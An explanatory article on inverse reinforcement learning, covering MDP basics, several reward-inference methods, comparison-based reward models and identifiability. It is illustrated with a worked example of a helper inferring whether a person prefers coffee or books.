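# Inverse reinforcement learning and helpers that are given the reward function

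## An agent, its principal and the reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out an agent's goals by watching what it does. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes it as recovering a reward function from behaviour that is assumed to be optimal. A reward function is a rule that gives each state of the world, or each combination of state and action, a number for how good it is for the agent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function is given, and a program searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as it can.

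The inverse problem matters partly because people want machines to act for them. The machine is the helper, and the person or agent it acts for is the principal. "Principal" comes from economics, where the standard example is an employer who sets incentives so that an employee, in pursuing them, also makes the employer money. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) borrow the term in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but note that the trouble with an employee comes from the employee's own desires. On their account, a robot goes wrong only because it lacks information that the principal has, so a designer who could specify the right reward function could simply program it in. This fairly describes their model, in which the robot works for the human's reward by construction, but it is less obviously true of systems whose goals come from training.

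A designer needs to know how much worse off a helper is when it has only the principal's behaviour to learn from. A helper with direct access to the reward function can evaluate it at any state and action. This removes uncertainty about the reward and avoids the errors that a wrong model of the principal would introduce when estimating it. The helper must still predict what the principal will do, and someone must still check that the function matches what the principal wants.

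Serving a reward function is also different from having one. A robot that watches someone in the morning can learn that they want coffee, but as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, the aim is not to make the robot want coffee itself. Their simple solution is to give the robot the fixed objective of maximizing the human's reward. The robot gets better at this as it learns the human's reward function.

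### The decision problem

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in their 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, define an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model and a reward function. The transition model T(s, a, s′) is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. The reward function R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action.

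They illustrate the loop with an agent in state 65, where it has four possible actions. It takes action 2, receives a reward of 7 and moves to state 15. There it takes action 1, which gives it a reward of -4 and returns it to state 65. It takes action 2 again, but this time the reward is 5 and the next state is 44. The results differ because both the rewards and the moves involve chance. The theory requires only that the probabilities stay the same over time.

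An agent that acts many times needs a way to add up rewards that arrive at different moments. The common choice is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Kaelbling and colleagues offer three readings of γ: an interest rate, the probability of surviving another step, or a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum finite. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 then counts for 0.86 today if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to get the reward sooner. With γ = 0, the agent considers only the next reward.

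Which route is best for an agent can depend on how it weighs the future, even when the rewards stay the same. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a small environment with three routes out of the starting state. An agent that counts only the next five steps gets 6 from the first route and nothing from the other two, so it takes the first. An agent that looks ahead forever with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 values the three routes at 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, and takes the second. An agent that maximises its average reward per step takes the third. A helper that knows every number in its principal's reward function can therefore still pick the wrong route if it is wrong about how the principal weighs the future.

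Two further quantities do most of the work in what follows. The value of a policy at a state, Vπ(s), is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π. The value of an action, Qπ(s, a), is the same thing for an agent that takes a first and follows π afterwards. The best achievable values, V∗ and Q∗, satisfy a pair of equations named after Richard Bellman:

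V∗(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V∗(s′) ]

Q∗(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) maxₐ′ Q∗(s′, a′)

Both sums run over the possible next states s′. The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted expected value of the next state. An agent that has Q∗ doesn't need to look further ahead, because taking the action with the highest Q∗ in each state is an optimal policy. There may be several optimal policies, but they all have the same values.

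All of this assumes that a reward function can express what the principal wants. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. Murphy thinks whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes, and he notes that a function of only the present state and action is often too narrow. His example is the instruction to shear a sheep for its wool in the video game Minecraft. A single frame may not show whether the player has done it, so the reward has to depend on a stretch of history. A reward of the form R(s, a) is good enough for most of the theory, but using it means making an assumption about what the principal wants.

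### Planning with the reward function in hand

An agent that has both the transition model and the reward function can compute a policy before it acts. The simplest method is value iteration, which starts with any guess at the values, such as zero everywhere, puts that guess into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for V∗, takes the result as the new guess, and repeats.

Murphy gives an example small enough to work through by hand. Three squares stand in a column with an exit at each end, and the agent moves up or down. Entering the bottom exit gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9. After one sweep the bottom square is worth 1, because it is next to the rewarded exit, and the other two are still worth 0. After the second sweep the middle square is worth 0.9, and after the third the top square is worth 0.81. A fourth sweep changes nothing. From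 the middle square, going down is worth 0.9 and going up is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, because the agent would have to come back, so it goes down. With γ = 0 both moves from the middle square are worth 0, and with γ = 1 both are worth 1, so in either case the values give the agent no reason to prefer the shorter route.

Each sweep of value iteration reduces the largest error in the values to at most γ times its previous size. Kaelbling and colleagues also give a stopping rule. Once the values from two successive sweeps differ by less than ε at every state, the policy that acts on those values falls short of the best possible by at most 2εγ/(1 − γ). A sweep takes a number of steps proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states, and twenty yes-or-no features make more than a million states. Designers therefore use approximations for large problems, so a helper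 that knows exactly what its principal wants may still plan badly.

The helper faces a second problem when the principal also acts in the same world. In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the next state depends on the human's action as well as the robot's. To plan, the helper needs an assumption about what the human will do, which the reward function alone doesn't provide. The two may also disagree about how their actions affect the world, even if they share a reward function. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) studies a pair who agree on the rewards but may disagree about the transition probabilities.

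### What a helper may have to work with

Helpers differ in how much of the reward they can see, and three levels of access need separate names.

With **direct access**, which value iteration used above, the helper can look up R(s, a) for every state and action, including those that never occur. It can therefore learn that an action is terrible without anyone taking it.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns from **sampled rewards**. After each action, it sees the reward for that action but not the rewards that other actions would have earned. A standard method for this case is Q-learning. After each step, the agent moves its estimate of Q(s, a) slightly towards r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward it just received and s′ is the new state. The estimates converge to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and gradually makes its corrections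 smaller.

Kaelbling and colleagues describe a gambler in front of several slot machines with unknown odds. If the best machine happens to pay badly on the first few pulls, a gambler who always plays the machine with the best record so far may never go back to it. The gambler therefore needs to sometimes try machines that look worse. When a helper experiments in this way, its principal bears the losses, and someone also has to supply the reward numbers.

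**Behaviour only** is the case IRL was designed for. The helper sees states and the principal's actions in them, but no rewards. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng use driving to show why IRL is needed. A good driver trades off many things at once and would struggle to write down the exact weights, but can easily show someone how to drive.

A program that can observe only behaviour can copy it. Murphy describes this as behaviour cloning, which treats the demonstrations as a list of states labelled with the right action and trains a classifier on the list. The copy may be accurate in the states the expert visited, but its small mistakes lead it into other states, where it has no examples to follow. A more basic problem for a helper is that its job is usually different from the principal's. If a colleague rushes to the printer before every meeting,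 the helper should perhaps fetch her printouts instead of running alongside her. To infer what would be good for her from what she does, the helper needs at least an estimate of her reward function, which IRL algorithms are designed to produce.

Real set-ups often mix the levels. In *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them* (2021), the helper watches part of another agent's path and then decides whether to open a shortcut for it. When it decides, it can see only the agent's behaviour, not its reward function or policy. During training, though, the helper learned from sampled rewards, since it received a reward whenever the other agent succeeded, minus a penalty for intervening. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), the helper acts for a human through a series of tasks, and the human gives a demonstration only after the helper has surprised them by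 doing something worse than they would have done. The adviser in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) knows neither the reward function of the agent it advises nor that agent's biases. The biases matter because inferring what an agent wants from its behaviour requires some view of how wants turn into behaviour. A helper with direct access to the reward function doesn't need that view in order to know the reward.

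### Ana, the café and the library

We can measure the difference in a small example. Each afternoon Ana walks either to a café, where she has a coffee, or to a library, where she gets a book. Her helper considers two hypotheses about her. Under hypothesis C, coffee is worth 2 to her and a book 1. Under hypothesis B, coffee is worth 1 and a book 2. The café is next door, so walking there doesn't reduce her reward. Walking to the library reduces it by 2.

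| | Coffee | Book | Trip to the café | Trip to the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis C | 2 | 1 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Hypothesis B | 1 | 2 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

Ana's home is the state, the two trips are the actions, and the last two columns give their values. Each trip ends the afternoon, so discounting has no effect. The café is the better trip whether Ana is a coffee person or a book person, so if she always takes the better trip, she goes to the café under both hypotheses.

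Now the helper can bring one item to Ana's home, so she doesn't have to walk. The item is worth 2 to her if it is the one she prefers and 1 if it isn't. A helper with direct access to the reward function looks up both values, brings the item she prefers and gets 2 at once. Another helper has only watched her walk. If it assigned equal probability to the two hypotheses at the start, it still does, and its expected reward is ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 whichever item it brings.

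If the helper makes a delivery every afternoon, sampled rewards are worth less than direct access to the reward function but more than observing Ana's behaviour alone. Let γ = 0.9 from one afternoon to the next, and suppose that Ana keeps walking to the café as before. A helper with direct access gets 2 every day, for a discounted total of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. If Ana instead tells the helper honestly how much each delivery was worth to her, the first delivery is a guess with an expected reward of 1.5, but her answer shows which hypothesis is true. The helper then gets 2 a day, for an expected total of 1.5 + 0.9 × 20 = 19.5. A helper that sees only her walks can never improve on the guess and expects 1.5/(1 − 0.9) = 15. Direct access yields 20 only if the function is Ana's. If someone installs hypothesis B in the helper and Ana is a coffee person, it will bring her a book every afternoon with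 full confidence, for a total of 10.

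## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Ana's helper learned nothing from her walks because it assumed that she always takes the better trip. With a looser assumption, it could have learned something. Every IRL method needs an assumption about how a reward function leads to actions, and a way to choose among the many reward functions that fit the same behaviour.

In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) described an observer who must work out which reward function an agent is optimising. The observer has a model of the agent's environment, records of what the agent did in many different circumstances, and records of what it sensed. According to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), the idea goes back to Kalman, who posed the problem of inverse optimal control in 1964 and solved a simple case. Ng and Russell put the problem of inferring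 rewards in terms of MDPs in 2000. Most later work also leaves out the records of what the agent sensed and assumes that agent and observer both see the state exactly.

### The procedure

An IRL program starts with an MDP that lacks a reward function, a set of trajectories (sequences of states and actions), and a model of how the principal chooses. Some methods take the principal's whole policy instead of trajectories. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, give a template that many methods follow:

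1. Treat the observed behaviour as the solution of an MDP whose reward function is unknown.
2. Pick a form for the reward function, with adjustable numbers in it, and start from a guess.
3. Solve the MDP for the current guess and see what behaviour results.
4. Adjust the numbers so that this behaviour comes closer to the observed behaviour.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the two are close enough.

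In step 2 the designer can give each state its own number, which is practical only in small environments, or use a weighted sum of features. A feature is a measurable aspect of a state, such as whether a car is in the middle lane. The designer supplies the features and the program finds the weights, so if the principal cares about something that isn't among the features, the program can't find it. A neural network can learn its own features, but it has many more numbers to fit and needs more data. Step 3 takes the most computation because the program has to solve the planning problem described earlier again for every new guess.

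The output is usually a single reward function, though some methods return a probability distribution over reward functions, and others a policy. The output's quality is hard to measure. Doubling every reward doesn't change the principal's best actions, so two functions with very different numbers may be equally good. Functions that differ at only a few states may also lead to very different behaviour. One measure that Arora and Doshi discuss is the inverse learning error, which is the gap between the value of the principal's policy and the value of the learned policy, both calculated under the true reward function. Researchers can compute it only in experiments where they know the true function.

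### Why not just copy the actions?

A program can copy the principal's actions without inferring a reward function. The main reason to infer one anyway is that environments change. Arora and Doshi point out that if a robot's movements start to go wrong more often, a copied policy may become useless. The robot's goal stays the same, so a program that has the reward function can compute a new policy.

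*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of work in economics and machine learning, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot once by imitation and once with an IRL method designed to separate the reward from the environment. When they disabled two of the robot's legs, the version trained by imitation failed completely, while the version with the inferred reward function developed a new crawling gait.

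Economists infer preferences for the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation, so past purchases don't directly show what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust summarise a 2022 study that estimated what Danish consumers want from their cars and then simulated other tax rates. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Adding a helper to someone's life also changes their circumstances, so past behaviour alone won't show what happens next.

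These benefits depend on the inferred function describing only the principal's preferences, not local conditions as well. Rawat and Rust warn that a car with a reward function inferred from city driving may do badly on country roads.

### Making the observed behaviour optimal

Ng and Russell assumed that the agent acts optimally, and asked which reward functions would make its behaviour optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and the actions are labelled so that the agent takes a₁ in every state. Let P_a be the table of transition probabilities for action a, with one row for each current state and one column for each next state, and let R be the list of rewards, with one number per state. The values of the agent's policy are the discounted sums of future rewards from each state. In matrix form, they are V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.

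The immediate reward is the same whichever action the agent takes, so only the next state matters. Action a₁ is therefore optimal everywhere if P_a₁V is at least as large as P_aV in every state, for every other action a. Substituting the formula for V gives the condition in Ng and Russell's paper, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, derives from the Bellman equations in the same way:

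(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a₁

In words, the agent can never expect to do better by taking a different action once and then going back to its usual policy.

This condition is weak, as an example with two states shows. Someone decides each hour whether to spend the next hour in the garden or the kitchen, and always chooses the garden. The matrix condition then reduces to R(garden) ≥ R(kitchen). A reward of 1 for the garden and 0 for the kitchen satisfies this, and so does 0 for both. A reward function that is zero everywhere always satisfies the condition, because it makes any behaviour optimal.

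Ng and Russell therefore needed a rule for picking one function from this set. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains the two preferences that they added. They wanted the observed action to beat the next-best action by as much as possible, and they wanted the rewards to be small, with most of them at zero. Both preferences fit into a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently:

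maximise Σₛ minₐ [(P_a₁(s) − P_a(s))(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

Here P_a(s) is the row of P_a for state s, and the minimum runs over the actions other than a₁. The solution must satisfy the optimality condition, and every reward must lie between −R_max and R_max. The first sum is the margin, and the second penalises large rewards with a strength λ that the designer sets.

For the garden and the kitchen, the objective is 2(R(garden) − R(kitchen)) − λ(|R(garden)| + |R(kitchen)|). If λ is below 2, the programme gives the garden R_max and the kitchen −R_max. If λ is above 2, it gives both 0. Nothing in the person's behaviour shows that the kitchen is as bad as the garden is good, or that both are neutral. These values result from the designer's choice of λ, so a helper shouldn't treat the sizes of the rewards as observed.

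The linear programme also needs the agent's complete policy. Ng and Russell gave a third algorithm for the more common case where the observer has only sample trajectories. It represents the reward as a weighted sum of features and looks for weights that give the observed behaviour more reward than a growing list of other policies.

### Matching the principal's features

Abbeel and Ng turned this idea into a method with a guarantee. They assume that the true reward is R∗(s) = w∗ · φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of k features with values between 0 and 1 and w∗ is an unknown list of weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. They then define the feature expectations of a policy as

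μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) | π]

The feature expectations of a policy π, written μ(π), are the amounts of each feature the policy can expect to accumulate, with later amounts discounted. For a driver, one entry might be discounted time in the middle lane and another the discounted number of collisions. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with true weights w∗, the value of the policy is w∗ · μ(π). A policy whose feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's therefore differs from the expert's policy in value by at most ε, whatever the true weights are, as long as the weight vector has length at most 1.

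The algorithm finds such a policy in steps:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with a total length of at most 1, under which the expert beats the best policy on the list by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is ε or less, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

At the end, the designer can test the policies on the list and pick one. Alternatively, the program can mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each run, so that the average feature expectations come close to the expert's.

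The number of demonstrations the guarantee requires depends on the number of features, not the number of states. Abbeel and Ng show that 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough for the result to hold with probability 1 − δ, where k is the number of features, ε is the tolerance and γ is the discount factor. With 22 features, γ = 0.9, a 5% chance of failure and a tolerance of 1, when the largest possible total reward is 10, the formula gives about 30,000 demonstrations. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the formula covers the worst case. If the features don't quite capture the true reward, performance degrades in proportion to the largest error in representing that reward.

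Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm may not recover the true reward function. This is fine for a robot that takes over the driver's own task, because it will do about as well as the driver, but it is a serious limit for a helper like Ana's, which has a different job.

### Allowing for mistakes

People don't always take the best action, and their behaviour may not be optimal under any sensible reward function. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by giving every action some probability:

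P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ∗(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(βQ∗(s, a′))

Researchers call an agent that follows this rule Boltzmann-rational. Better actions are more likely, and β sets how much more likely. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it takes the best action almost every time. The observer starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each candidate reward function before any observations. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior by the probability of each observed action:

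P(R | observations) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

The result is the posterior, a new probability distribution over reward functions.

Ana's trips to the café and the library are worth 2 and −1 under hypothesis C, and 1 and 0 under hypothesis B. With β = 1, she goes to the café with probability e²/(e² + e⁻¹) = 0.953 under C and e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) = 0.731 under B. The café is better by 3 under C but by only 1 under B, so Ana would go to the library more often if she were a book person, as B supposes. Each trip to the café is therefore slight evidence for C.

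| What the helper has seen | Probability of C | Expected value of delivering coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.500 | 1.50 |
| 1 trip to the café | 0.566 | 1.57 |
| 10 trips to the café | 0.934 | 1.93 |
| 10 trips to the café, 1 to the library | 0.713 | 1.71 |

After ten trips, the helper is close to the 2 it would get with direct access. One trip to the library offsets the evidence from more than six trips to the café, since it is nearly six times as likely under B as under C. These results depend on β, because the walks are informative only if the helper assumes that Ana makes mistakes at a particular rate. If it assumes the wrong rate, its confidence will be wrong too.

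Ramachandran and Amir prove that a helper with a posterior over reward functions maximises expected value by following the policy that is optimal for the average reward function under that posterior. After Ana's first trip, the average reward is 1.566 for a coffee and 1.434 for a book, so the helper brings coffee. The theorem applies to a helper that fixes its policy now. A helper that could learn more along the way might do better by first finding out more about the reward function.

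Realistic problems have far too many reward functions to list, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from the posterior. Their program repeatedly proposes a small random change to the current reward function and accepts it with a probability that depends on the posterior probabilities of the old and new functions. A small change in the rewards often leaves the best policy unchanged, and when it doesn't, a few steps of planning from the old policy usually produce the new one. Step 3 of the template therefore takes much less computation. The average of the samples estimates the average reward function under the posterior.

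The prior lets a designer add knowledge that the demonstrations don't contain. For a planning task, the designer might expect a few states to have high rewards and many to have low ones. For an adventure game, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior under which similar situations tend to have related rewards. They also show that Ng and Russell's linear programme, which penalises large rewards, returns the most probable reward function under one particular prior, in which most rewards are close to zero. In tests on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and imperfect agents, the Bayesian method came closer than Ng and Russell's to both the true rewards and the best achievable values.

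### Probabilities for whole paths

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, began with a gap in feature matching. When the demonstrations are imperfect, many mixtures of policies match the same features, and Abbeel and Ng's method has no principled way to choose among them. Ziebart and colleagues choose the probability distribution over paths with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads its probability most evenly while still matching the observed features. It therefore adds no preference that the features don't require. When actions have certain outcomes, the distribution has a simple form:

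P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z

Here f(path) is the total of each feature along the path, θ is the list of reward weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely.

This differs from the Bayesian model, which assigns probabilities one action at a time. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. The action-by-action model gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, because the driver first chooses between two roads, one of which later splits in two. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. From B to A the road forks differently, so the action-by-action probabilities change even though the routes are the same.

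To fit the weights, the program repeats a cycle. It works backwards from the destination to find the probability of each action in each state, works forwards from the start to find how often the driver would visit each state, and then compares the features the model predicts with those in the data. If real drivers drive more motorway miles than the model predicts, the program raises the weight on motorway miles. The cycle ends when the predicted and observed features match. The resulting weights are also the maximum-likelihood weights, meaning those that make the observed paths most probable.

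The group tested this on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. Their road map had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described the road types, speeds, lanes and turns along a route. They trained each model on a fifth of the usable trips and gave it the start and destination of each of the other 7,403 trips.

| Model | Share of route distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the distance correct |
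|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action by action | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

This figure is a share of distance, although Rawat and Rust describe it as nearly 80% of paths. The model got at least 90% of the route right on only about half the trips. It beat the action-by-action model by just 1.5 percentage points on distance. All three IRL methods did better than assuming that drivers take the fastest route.

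The 2008 formula is only approximate when actions have uncertain outcomes. It can treat a lucky outcome as if the agent had chosen it, so the agent seems more willing to take risks than it is. Ziebart and co-authors corrected this in 2010 with maximum causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices.

### The same model in economics

Economists had been working on this problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. In their version, people always take the action that is best for them, but the observer can't see everything they take into account. Each action has a visible reward plus a private "shock", such as a sore knee or a friend waiting at the library. If the shocks follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities have exactly the Boltzmann form. John Rust, who co-wrote the 2026 survey, extended this model in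 1987 from single choices to sequences of choices.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two fields have the same model. In both, the value of an action, with shocks of standard size (which corresponds to β = 1), satisfies

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) log Σₐ′ exp Q(s′, a′)

and the probability of an action is proportional to exp Q(s, a). The only change from the ordinary Bellman equation is that a smoothed maximum, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, replaces the maximum. Given the same reward function and discount factor, economists and IRL researchers predict the same behaviour, and no amount of data on states and actions can separate their two explanations of why people's choices vary.

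Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood differs slightly because it uses the ordinary Q∗. Their agent may make a mistake now but will act perfectly from the next step onwards. This makes no difference for Ana, because each trip ends the afternoon.

The choice between the two explanations can matter to a helper even though the data can't show which is correct. Suppose Ana goes to the library one afternoon. If the randomness in her choices is error, she made a mistake, and a helper might help her by steering her back to the café. On the economists' account, she had a reason the helper couldn't see, and steering her back would leave her worse off.

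Recent work treats probabilistic methods as the main approach. Rawat and Rust present the older margin methods as one way of choosing a single reward function from many. They repeat Ziebart's objection that these methods treat a demonstration as clearly better than the alternatives, when real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor. Kang's note covers both economists' methods and neural-network methods from machine learning.

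Much of the newer work tries to reduce the computation in step 3. One approach plans only a few steps ahead before each update of the reward. Another learns directly from recorded moves between states, without a transition model. GLADIUS, a 2025 method by Kang and co-authors, fits one neural network to the values Q(s, a) and another to the expected value of the next state. It then subtracts the discounted expected value from Q(s, a) to get the reward. The method requires the reward of one action in each state to be known in advance, an assumption that economists have long made too.

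The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Researchers there fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, to capture how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Routes recommended using it were 16–24% better on the researchers' measure of route quality. This is an easier test than one where the helper has a job of its own, because the helper and the principal have nearly the same task of finding the traveller a good route.

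### Comparisons, corrections and other choices

Demonstrations are only one kind of evidence about a reward function. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that many others fit into the same formula. The helper needs to know which options the person was choosing from, and what each option would mean for the robot's behaviour. It can then treat the choice c as Boltzmann-rational:

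P(c | R) = exp(βR(c)) / Σ exp(βR(c′))

R(c) is the total reward of the robot behaviour that goes with option c, and the sum runs over every option the person had.

| What the person does | What they chose from | What the helper compares |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two robot trajectories | The two trajectories | One trajectory with the other |
| Demonstrates a task | Every trajectory they could have shown | The demonstration with all the alternatives |
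| Pushes a robot's arm aside | Every push they could have given | The new path with the paths after other pushes |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping now with carrying on |

On this account, switching a robot off shows that the person probably preferred a halt to whatever the robot was about to do, and the robot can use what it learns about this preference in other situations. As β grows without limit, the formula becomes a set of inequalities in which the chosen option has at least as much reward as every alternative, which is the same form as Ng and Russell's condition.

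Jeon and colleagues note a risk in the second column. When someone picks from two trajectories on a screen, the helper knows what the options were. For a demonstration or a push, it has to guess the options, and if it includes some the person didn't have, it will draw the wrong conclusions.

A helper can learn as much from one well-chosen question as from several observations. Suppose Ana's helper stands at her door with a coffee and a book and asks her to take one. With β = 1, she takes the coffee with probability e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.731 under C and 0.269 under B. If she takes it, the probability of C rises from 0.5 to 0.731. The helper would have to see almost four walks to the café to raise it as much, because the walks depend on the distance to the library as well as her taste in coffee and books. The helper can also combine the two kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities.

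Training a reward model for a language model is a large-scale version of the comparison case. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A neural network gives the answers scores R₁ and R₂, and the formula with β = 1 converts these into the probability that a person would prefer the first answer, 1/(1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))). Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If one answer scores 1 point more than the other, the predicted probability that a person would prefer it is about 73%.

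Learning a reward from comparisons takes much less computation than inferring one from demonstrations. The sum in the formula has only two terms, and people compare finished answers, so the program doesn't need to solve a planning problem for each new guess at the reward. But someone has to collect the comparisons, and the network learns only from the kinds of answers that people saw.

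## Checking what behaviour can settle

More walks would have made Ana's helper surer of one of its two hypotheses, but some questions about a reward function stay open however long a helper watches. To find them, suppose the helper knows the transition model, has unlimited data and has the right model of how its principal chooses (including what the principal believes about the world). As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, the helper can then learn the principal's policy exactly by counting how often the principal takes each action in each state. The reward function is identifiable if only one function fits that policy, or if all the functions that fit differ only in ways that don't matter.

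Whether ambiguity about the reward function matters depends on the helper's job. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) offers a test that applies to any kind of data and any use of the result. The test considers all the reward functions that would produce the same data. The ambiguity is harmless if they all give the same answer for the job, but if any two give different answers, more data of the same kind won't settle which is right.

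### The feasible reward set

Suppose that the principal always acts optimally. The zero reward function, as the garden example showed, then explains every policy. Finding one function that fits is therefore trivial, as Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, note. They aim for the feasible reward set instead, which contains every reward function under which the observed policy is optimal. With discounting, these are the functions of the form

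R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) − A(s, a)

Here V can assign any number to each state. A(s, a) is zero for the actions the principal takes, and zero or more for the others. Under the resulting reward function, V(s) is the value of state s, and A(s, a) is how much value the principal would lose by taking action a once in state s. Setting both V and A to zero gives the zero reward function.

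Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Adding 5 to every reward raises every value by 5/(1 − γ) and doesn't change any choice, as long as the principal can't make the task longer or shorter. Doubling every reward doesn't change the best actions. A Boltzmann-rational principal's choices depend on β times the values, so it behaves the same if the rewards double and β halves. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) deal with this in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* by fixing β at 1 and measuring rewards in the resulting units. The unknown scale doesn't matter while the helper compares outcomes for one person, but it does once the helper has to weigh Ana's coffee against its own running costs or against what someone else wants.

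States that the principal never visits add to the ambiguity about the reward function. If Ana always acts optimally and never goes to the swimming pool, her reward for swimming could have almost any value that doesn't make the trip better than going to the café. A Boltzmann-rational Ana would sometimes go to the pool, so in the long run the only states without data would be those she can't reach. These states may matter most for a helper, because it can make some of them reachable.

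### Potential shaping

Two reward functions can have the same A and still differ in V. Researchers call the change from one to the other potential shaping. To carry it out, pick a number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and compute

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′) Φ(s′)

The agent gains the potential of the state it is in and pays the discounted potential of the state it enters. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the extra rewards add up to

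[Φ(s₀) − γΦ(s₁)] + γ[Φ(s₁) − γΦ(s₂)] + γ²[Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₃)] + …

The amount subtracted at each step cancels the amount added at the next, so only Φ(s₀) remains. Every plan that starts in s₀ therefore gains the same amount, and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Φ(s). An optimal agent makes the same choice because the values of all its actions rise equally. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, the factor exp(βΦ(s)) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the choice probability and cancels. Kang gives the same argument for the model with a smoothed maximum, which also rises by Φ(s) when every value in it does.

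Shaping can change what a helper ought to do for Ana. Split each of her afternoons into two steps, the walk and the item at the end of it, with no discounting between them. Now give the library a potential of −2 and everything else a potential of 0:

| | Walk to the café | Coffee | Walk to the library | Book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis B | 0 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Hypothesis B after shaping | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

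In both rows, the café trip is worth 1 and the library trip is worth 0, so Ana behaves the same way. But a helper that can bring one item to her home should bring the book if the first row is correct and the coffee if the second is. The earlier example avoided this problem because the walk to the library was worth −2 to her under both hypotheses. Without knowing that value, a helper could not tell from any number of walks whether Ana likes books and dislikes the walk, or cares about neither.

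### What mistakes reveal

A principal that sometimes errs gives away more than a perfect one, because the rarity of a mistake shows how costly it is. Cao and colleagues prove that if the principal follows the Boltzmann rule with the smoothed maximum, and so takes every action with some probability, the reward functions that fit its policy π are exactly those of the form

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′) v(s′)

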